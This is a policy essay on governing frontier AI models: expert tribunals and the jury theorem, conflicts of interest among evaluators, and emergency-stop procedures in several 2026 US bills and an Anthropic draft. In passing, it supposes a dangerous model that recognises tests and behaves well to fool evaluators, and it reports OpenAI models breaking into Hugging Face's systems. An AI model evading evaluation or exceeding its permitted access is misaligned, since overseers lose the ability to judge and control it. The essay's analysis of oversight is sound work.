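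In a dispute over an AI model, whoever chooses the question put to an expert tribunal may determine the outcome. The developer might ask whether the model tells users anything about pathogens that they could not find in a library. The developer's opponents might ask whether it helps a biology student finish a dangerous experiment that she would otherwise have abandoned. The tribunal could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

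The philosopher Richard Rudner identified a further difficulty in 1953. Scientists have to decide whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A judge who fears an epidemic will demand more evidence before calling a model harmless than one who worries mainly about delaying medical research. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need only report a probability and can let others decide how to act on it. That approach would suit a science court for AI, but the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case declined to give probabilities, even though they had months to study it.

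Developers would also be trying to prove a negative. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, observed that it is inherently hard to show that an effect is absent. His *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981) gives the example of a claim that five gallons of apple juice a year harms people, which defenders of apple juice could hardly disprove. A science court might often have to report that nobody knows whether a model is dangerous.

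Still, an imperfect separation of facts from values can be useful. Elected legislators could write the question themselves, for instance by asking for the probability that a model would enable someone without specialist training to cause more than 1,000 deaths within a year. The experts would then have less room to let their own values affect the answer.

### The jury theorem and experts who think alike

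The tribunals above have several members partly because a group can be more accurate than any one person in it. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. Suppose each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

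Take a tribunal of three people who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or about 78%.

With five members the figure rises to about 84%. But now suppose that half the time all five simply share one view, perhaps because they rely on the same test. On those occasions they are only as accurate as one person, so the overall figure falls to

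0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77%.

Five partly independent experts are then slightly worse than three fully independent ones, and adding more people hardly helps.

| Members, each right 70% of the time | Majority right if members are independent | Majority right if they share one view half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 61 | Over 99% | 85% |

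In the last column, no number of members could push the accuracy above 85%.

AI safety is a small field, so its experts are unlikely to be independent in Condorcet's sense. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of one of its research centres sit on the EU panel. Seven names on the panel's list also appear among the co-authors of one paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). None of this is improper, and a panel without these people would probably know less. But colleagues tend to read the same papers and trust the same methods, and many experts depend on the developer's own test results.

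A shared flaw could make a group less accurate than a single member. If a dangerous model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, each expert who reads the results may be more likely to call it safe than unsafe. Five independent experts who are each right 40% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 32% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding more such experts makes the majority even less likely to be right, so a larger majority is not reassuring.

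The best remedy for shared errors is to choose panel members who make different mistakes. A virologist or a nuclear safety engineer might understand a language model less well than the machine learning researchers on the panel but notice a problem they had all missed. Members could also write down their estimates before discussing them, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway the others.

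The theorem also assumes that the majority decides, which makes sense if approving an unsafe model and blocking a safe one are equally bad. Suppose five independent members are each right 70% of the time about safe and unsafe models alike. Under majority rule, they approve 16% of unsafe models and block 16% of safe ones. If any two members could block a release, they would approve only 3% of unsafe models but block 47% of safe ones. Choosing between these rules means deciding how many useful models to give up to stop one dangerous one, so the legislature, not the experts, should choose the voting rule.

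By this reasoning, the EU's threshold for an alert seems too high. An alert only leads the AI Office to consider taking a closer look, so a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed danger. A third of the panel's members is enough to request documents, and the same share could reasonably be enough to issue an alert.

### Whether knowing better gives anyone the right to decide

An expert tribunal might lack legitimacy even if it was right more often than anyone else. The philosopher David Estlund puts the objection this way in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her patient ought to eat, for example, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

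Estlund grants that some people know more than others, but argues that authority has to be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He also worries that a group chosen for its education could share biases that nobody has yet identified, which would cancel the benefit of its knowledge.

Choosing the members of an expert tribunal is a serious problem for AI, because the experts belong to recognisable camps. A tribunal of researchers who have spent years studying how AI could cause a catastrophe would probably reject more safety cases than a tribunal of engineers who build AI products. Each camp could reasonably argue that the other lacked the relevant expertise. Whoever appoints the tribunal could therefore influence its rulings for years without changing the law.

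In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, including the trade-offs between them, and experts and officials work out how to achieve those aims. Under this scheme, voters and their representatives would set the limit on acceptable risk from AI, and the tribunal would decide whether a particular model exceeded it.

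Citizens still need a way to tell whether the experts are pursuing the citizens' aims or their own. In later work, Christiano argues that overlapping knowledge makes this possible. A statistician can check part of a biologist's argument, a science journalist can follow part of the statistician's, and political parties and campaign groups can draw on all of them. This works best if several groups of experts can see the evidence. If only the developer and three tribunal members have read the safety case, very few people can do this checking.

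Aims and means are also harder to separate than the division suggests. If a tribunal required six more months of testing, patients might wait six months longer for a medical model, although the legislature had said nothing about delay. The legislature could reduce this problem by specifying how the tribunal should treat such harms, but no legislature will foresee all of them.

Supporters of a tribunal can answer much of Estlund's objection. His main target is government by experts, whereas a tribunal that applies a statutory limit has only one job. An ordinary majority can also abolish it. People who disagree with its assessment of a model still have a reason to accept its ruling, because their representatives wrote the limit and chose who would apply it. They lose that reason if the statute says only that a model must be "safe", because the experts would then decide how much risk is acceptable.

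Having elected politicians appoint the tribunal helps only if they can't pack it. The UK uses an independent commission to recommend legal chairs, and an AI law could do the same for technical members. The law could also require three members to be drawn by lot from a larger pool for each case, so that neither the government nor the developer could choose who hears it.

When a tribunal publishes its reasons, specialists outside it can point out mistakes, which helps even readers who can't follow the mathematics. If the tribunal also had to publish dissents, the public would learn whether the experts were unanimous or split two to one. An expert who disagreed with the result could at least see that someone had considered her argument. People who think only elected officials may impose a risk on the public would still object, but they would also have to object to most existing safety regulators.

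### Evaluators chosen and paid by developers

Many of the people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked, or hope to work, for a company that makes one, and some work for evaluators that developers hire. The EU panel's independence rule covers members' own contracts during their terms. It does not bar former employees of developers or mention contracts between a developer and a member's employer. However, members must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence.

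A stricter rule would exclude many of the best-informed people. Richard Talbott similarly argued about the science court that anyone competent to understand a dispute would probably already have firm views on it. Excluding members only from particular cases is a reasonable compromise. A former OpenAI employee could still judge a Google model, although she might not be neutral about her former employer's competitor.

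The 2019 study found no association between FDA committee members' conflicts of interest and the agency's decisions to depart from their advice. This finding is consistent with conflicts having affected how members voted, because the agency may have followed biased and unbiased advice equally often.

The problem is worse when developers choose and pay their evaluators, as they will under the Illinois law and the December commitments to the White House. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013, suggests how much this matters. Factories there ordinarily chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In the trial, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned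 auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from breaking the financial link and how much from the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would also be harder to adapt to AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. An AI regulator could at least rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests.

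Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for AI audits. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and working for developers. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and may gain if governments require more audits. However, most of these proposals would restrict auditors.

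The paper also defines four levels of assurance, according to how far an auditor has to trust the developer. At the first level, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information the developer supplies. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this, so even an entirely independent auditor could be misled.

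Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the board that Congress created in 2002 to supervise company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would make bad audits riskier for the firms that produce them. But if developers still chose their auditors, they could pick the most lenient accredited firm, so auditors should be assigned by a regulator or at random and paid through a levy on developers.

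## Orders, deadlines and burdens of proof in a disputed case

Even well-chosen evaluators need weeks to examine a disputed safety case, and a court challenge usually takes months. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that can keep selling a model until the last appeal may lose the case and still get most of what it wanted. Likewise, an official who can keep the model off the market for that long has in effect decided the case, even if a judge later rules against her.

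Several bills in Congress would let the government stop a model, and they deal with this problem in different ways. None has passed, and any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Who acts, who proves, for how long, and what silence means

An emergency order temporarily stops or limits the development, release or use of a model. Four rules determine how much power it gives.

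Who must act first determines whether a model is available during a dispute. A developer that needs approval can't release the model until a regulator grants it. If the developer may release without approval, the model stays available until the government stops it, which takes longer if the government needs a judge's permission.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests can't settle whether a model would help a beginner make nerve gas. The company can't release the model if it has to prove safety, but it can if the government has to prove danger. The standard of proof matters too. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance that the hazard is real, an official could probably act if the standard is reasonable grounds, but not if it is "more likely than not".

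The law also has to set how long an order lasts. A 45-day order that an official can renew without limit may amount to a ban.

Drafters most easily forget the rule for what happens if nobody decides in time. A rule that lets an order lapse at the deadline favours the developer, as does one that treats an undecided application as approved.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Under an earlier draft from June, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an evaluator found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

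The July bill lets the Commerce Secretary act alone. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, set out this procedure:

1. A licensed outside evaluator that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
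3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer all the information behind the order, and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must replace it with a final order that includes written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
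5. The developer can then sue in the federal trial court in Washington. Suing doesn't suspend the order, and the judge may overturn it only under the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" test.

No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer's only protection in those weeks is a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The burden of proof at that hearing is probably light. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending suppliers, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief.

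The trigger is also lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the three state laws, which require only that the risk be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the bill requires the Secretary to show that a material risk exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. The definitions don't specify how large a risk must be to count as material.

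But a safety case can be inadequate even when there is no emergency. The bill requires evaluators to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an evaluator thinks the precautions fall short but sees no imminent danger, the Secretary can't use an emergency order to stop the model.

Missed deadlines mostly help the developer, though not immediately. If the Secretary fails to decide the hearing within 30 days, the provisional order stays in force until its 45 days run out. The Secretary can't then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order to be in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. If a developer asks for its hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary has only five days between the deadline for the decision and the end of the order.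 A developer can also apply to have an order lifted. The Secretary has 14 days to answer, but the order stays in force if the Secretary misses that deadline.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order made on that ground. These limits might have prevented the June export order against Anthropic's Fable 5. But the bill's wording would allow a future Secretary to argue that a similar order was about foreign access to the model and not about catastrophic risk.

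### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with no sponsor and some penalties left blank. The bill does not name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices.

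Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model is dangerous, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

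| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Who must prove what | The Secretary, that "adequate evidence" supports the order | Commerce, that the model is dangerous |
| How closely a judge looks | Deferentially, after the final order | Afresh, before any order |
| First period | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
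| If nobody decides | The order lapses and the model returns | The model stays available |

Both texts use a 45-day period, but it begins before any judge has looked at the evidence in one and after a judge has ruled in the other.

Anthropic's draft also bars state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. According to Cimino, it does not affect the federal government's export controls or other national security powers. The draft therefore would not have prevented the order against Fable, although that order is the best evidence supporting the company's fear of arbitrary government action.

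### A hazard found on day 0

Suppose an evaluator finds on day 0 that a model already on sale can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and tells Commerce on day 3. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 5 without waiting for the developer's reply. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce needs until day 10 to write its petition. In both cases the court takes 14 days to rule, which would be quick. The July bill requires the court to set a schedule within ten days and move quickly, but sets no deadline for the judgment.

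| Day | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluator finds the hazard | Evaluator finds the hazard |
| 3 | Evaluator tells the Secretary | Evaluator tells Commerce |
| 5 | **Release stops** | Model still on sale |
| 10 | | Commerce files its petition |
| 15 | Developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day | |
| 24 | | **Court rules, and release stops if Commerce wins** |
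| 45 | Secretary decides the hearing and issues a final order | |
| 46 | Developer sues | |
| 60 | **Court rules** | |
| 69 | | First suspension ends |
| 135 | Final order lapses unless renewed | |

Anthropic's draft leaves a dangerous model on sale 19 days longer than the July bill does. The July bill keeps a harmless model off the market for 55 days before a judge rules, or 45 if the developer asks for its hearing on the day of the order. If the court took 60 days instead of 14, a dangerous model would stay on sale until day 70 under Anthropic's draft, and a ruling on a harmless one would not come until day 106 under the July bill.

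Which delay is worse depends on the stakes and on how often such alarms are right. Say, purely for illustration, that a harmless model is worth $10 million a day to its users and its developer, and that leaving a dangerous one on sale does a net $100 million of expected harm a day. Stopping first then wastes $550 million if the alarm is false, while waiting for the court costs $1.9 billion if it is true. If the court always gets the answer right, stopping first is better whenever the chance that the alarm is true exceeds

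$550 million ÷ ($550 million + $1,900 million) ≈ 22%.

If the possible harm is ten times as large, the figure falls to about 3%. An official would not need to be nearly sure before acting against a danger of that size, and requiring her to prove her case first would stop her from acting in most situations where she should.

### Whether the block should come first

Cimino defended the draft by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, so courts should "apply a meaningful standard". He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. He also accepted that the standard can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

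The fear of abuse is reasonable, because a Secretary who can shut down a company's main product for 45 days without involving a judge could use the threat alone to win concessions unrelated to safety. Anthropic had already lost 18 days of sales to an order it could hardly challenge.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially of threats, but thinks the draft draws the wrong conclusion from it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argues that the rule for blocking a model has to be "take it down first and we argue about it later". He writes that a judge can weigh the ordinary harms of workplace mistakes against benefits, while a mistake about a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He points out that the government can already block first in practice, as it did with Fable, and would prefer a formal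 power that developers could quickly challenge in court.

The comparison with workplace law also supports Anthropic less than it seems to. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary must petition a court to stop an imminent danger, but as Mowshowitz notes, the judge can issue a temporary order before the employer hears of the case. That order lasts up to five days, which gives the government time to argue for a longer one. The same act lets workers sue the Secretary for arbitrarily failing to seek an order. The emergency section of the July FRONTIER Act has no such protection against official inaction.

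Mining law goes further, because a 1977 statute on surface mines requires inspectors to halt work immediately if they find an imminent danger to the public. Mine operators objected that this denied them a hearing, but the Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Stopping work before a hearing is therefore an established practice in American safety law, at least where the hearing follows quickly. The July bill's thirty days for a hearing is slow by that standard.

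Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that the draft directs the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. American courts ordinarily have to consider both when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, so the draft would apparently give developers an advantage that other defendants don't have. A judge might still weigh the public danger without being instructed to, but adding one sentence would remove the doubt. Calvin also thinks the draft's limits on state courts would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

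Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that the evaluators could certify themselves and would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Mowshowitz notes that the evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce might therefore have to convince a sceptical judge using evidence that a lenient evaluator had collected, which makes its burden of proof heavier than it looks.

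After the leak, Cimino promised to rewrite the draft's language on state laws and said states should keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He offered only to continue the discussion about blocking.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about who should act first, because a mistaken block is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release, but Anthropic has the better one about how soon an independent person should review the order. Aviation law shows how to combine them. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate at once, but the airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

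In the example above, such a check could put a harmless model back on the market about a week after the order, reducing the loss from $550 million to $70 million. A few days may not be enough to determine whether the model can guide someone through making a pathogen, but they would be enough to find out if the Secretary had no evidence or was acting on a grudge.

### The bills of November and December

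Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which had become a discussion draft by early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

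| Proposal | Before release | Who examines the model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Private evaluators | Announced by Trahan without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval | Private evaluators | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests the model against its own standards | Government staff inside the company | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

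Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change in four months, since the July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

MONITOR makes developers wait for approval before release, so the government needs no emergency order to hold back a new model, and doubts about the evidence count against release. The government would still need one for a model that turned out to be dangerous after approval. Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm from models that are still inside the company, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models before internal use as well, and the July FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use.

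The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous and, separately, issue emergency orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues criticise the bill because most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. During those months, the Secretary could stop a model but would lack the embedded testers who could tell when to do so, and would therefore be more likely to stop a safe model or fail to stop a dangerous one.

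Some other proposals are less detailed or less advanced. *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (Law360) describes a bipartisan bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". Capability is a much easier test to meet than imminent risk, and many useful models might meet it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies, but would have overridden state AI laws. Senator John Kennedy planned a "kill switch" bill the same week, and senators told reporters that none of the Senate's AI bills was about to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

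Until Congress passes one of these, the informal approvals of 2026 continue, with no hearing date for the developer and no stated burden of proof for the government.

### When an evaluator misses the deadline

A law that requires approval has to specify what happens if the evaluator or the regulator misses the deadline. It can let the developer go ahead, which is called default approval, or make the developer wait.

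Under the US chemicals law of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency, and could usually start production if the agency had not acted within 90 days. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a decision on each chemical before production starts. If the agency is late, it must refund the company's fee and still finish the review. Since then the agency has often missed the 90-day deadline, and manufacturers have complained about the wait.

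An AI regulator could face the same choice soon after it opened. Suppose it can examine ten models a quarter and developers submit twelve. With default approval, two models go on sale unexamined every quarter. Those two would probably be among the models that raise the most questions, because such models take longest to review. If developers have to wait instead, the backlog grows by two models a quarter. After two years it reaches 16 models, and a new applicant waits almost five months for its review to start.

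Default approval also gives the developer a reason to be slow. A company could use up the regulator's time by answering questions late or sending 10,000 pages in the last week. The law can prevent this by pausing the deadline while the regulator waits for an answer. But an official who wants to avoid a decision could then keep asking questions. Frances Kelsey kept asking questions about thalidomide and turned out to be right, but not every official who does so will be.

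More staff would reduce the problem under either rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that one proposed approval system would bind only "in proportion to" the capacity of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would have to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, relying on government testing might be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing, and more independent.

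The default could also depend on what the regulator already knows. A model that was no more capable than one already approved could go on sale when the deadline passed. A model that had crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own tests would have to wait, but the regulator would have to publish the reason for the delay and finish within a fixed extension. If the regulator missed that date too, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, though not to approve the model. A late regulator could therefore hold up a model for longer than developers would like, but the alternative is to release the most worrying models because the regulator lacked the staff to finish reviewing them on time.

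### Models with public weights

All these procedures assume that someone can switch the model off, which nobody can do once the developer has published the weights.

An order under the July FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A website that kept hosting the weights for the developer might fall into that last group. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed copies and mergers with other models. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Each violation can cost up to $10 million, and every day counts as a new violation. A person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

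But the order wouldn't bind someone who downloaded the weights last month and has no connection with the developer, because he isn't acting in concert with it. Even if the order did bind him, nobody would know where his copy was. People in other countries would be even harder to reach. The rule on derived models applies only to those developed after the order, so it too depends on the Secretary acting early.

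Publishing the model's weights therefore changes the timeline above more than any of the legal rules do. If the developer published them on day 4, the order on day 5 would come too late under the July bill. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could publish until day 24, two weeks after Commerce revealed its concerns by filing its petition. Most developers would not publish weights to defeat a court case, but one that already planned to publish would have no legal reason to wait.

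An emergency power can't solve this, because it can be used only after someone discovers an emergency. The July bill comes closer by treating the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new report on the model's risks. But the developer may publish that report on the day of release. Requiring the report 30 days before release, and forbidding the release if the Secretary objects in that time, would give someone outside the company a chance to stop it. This would delay each open release by a month, both for developers and for the researchers who depend on their models. For most models the delay would serve no purpose, so the rule should apply only when the developer can't show that the model falls below the danger thresholds.
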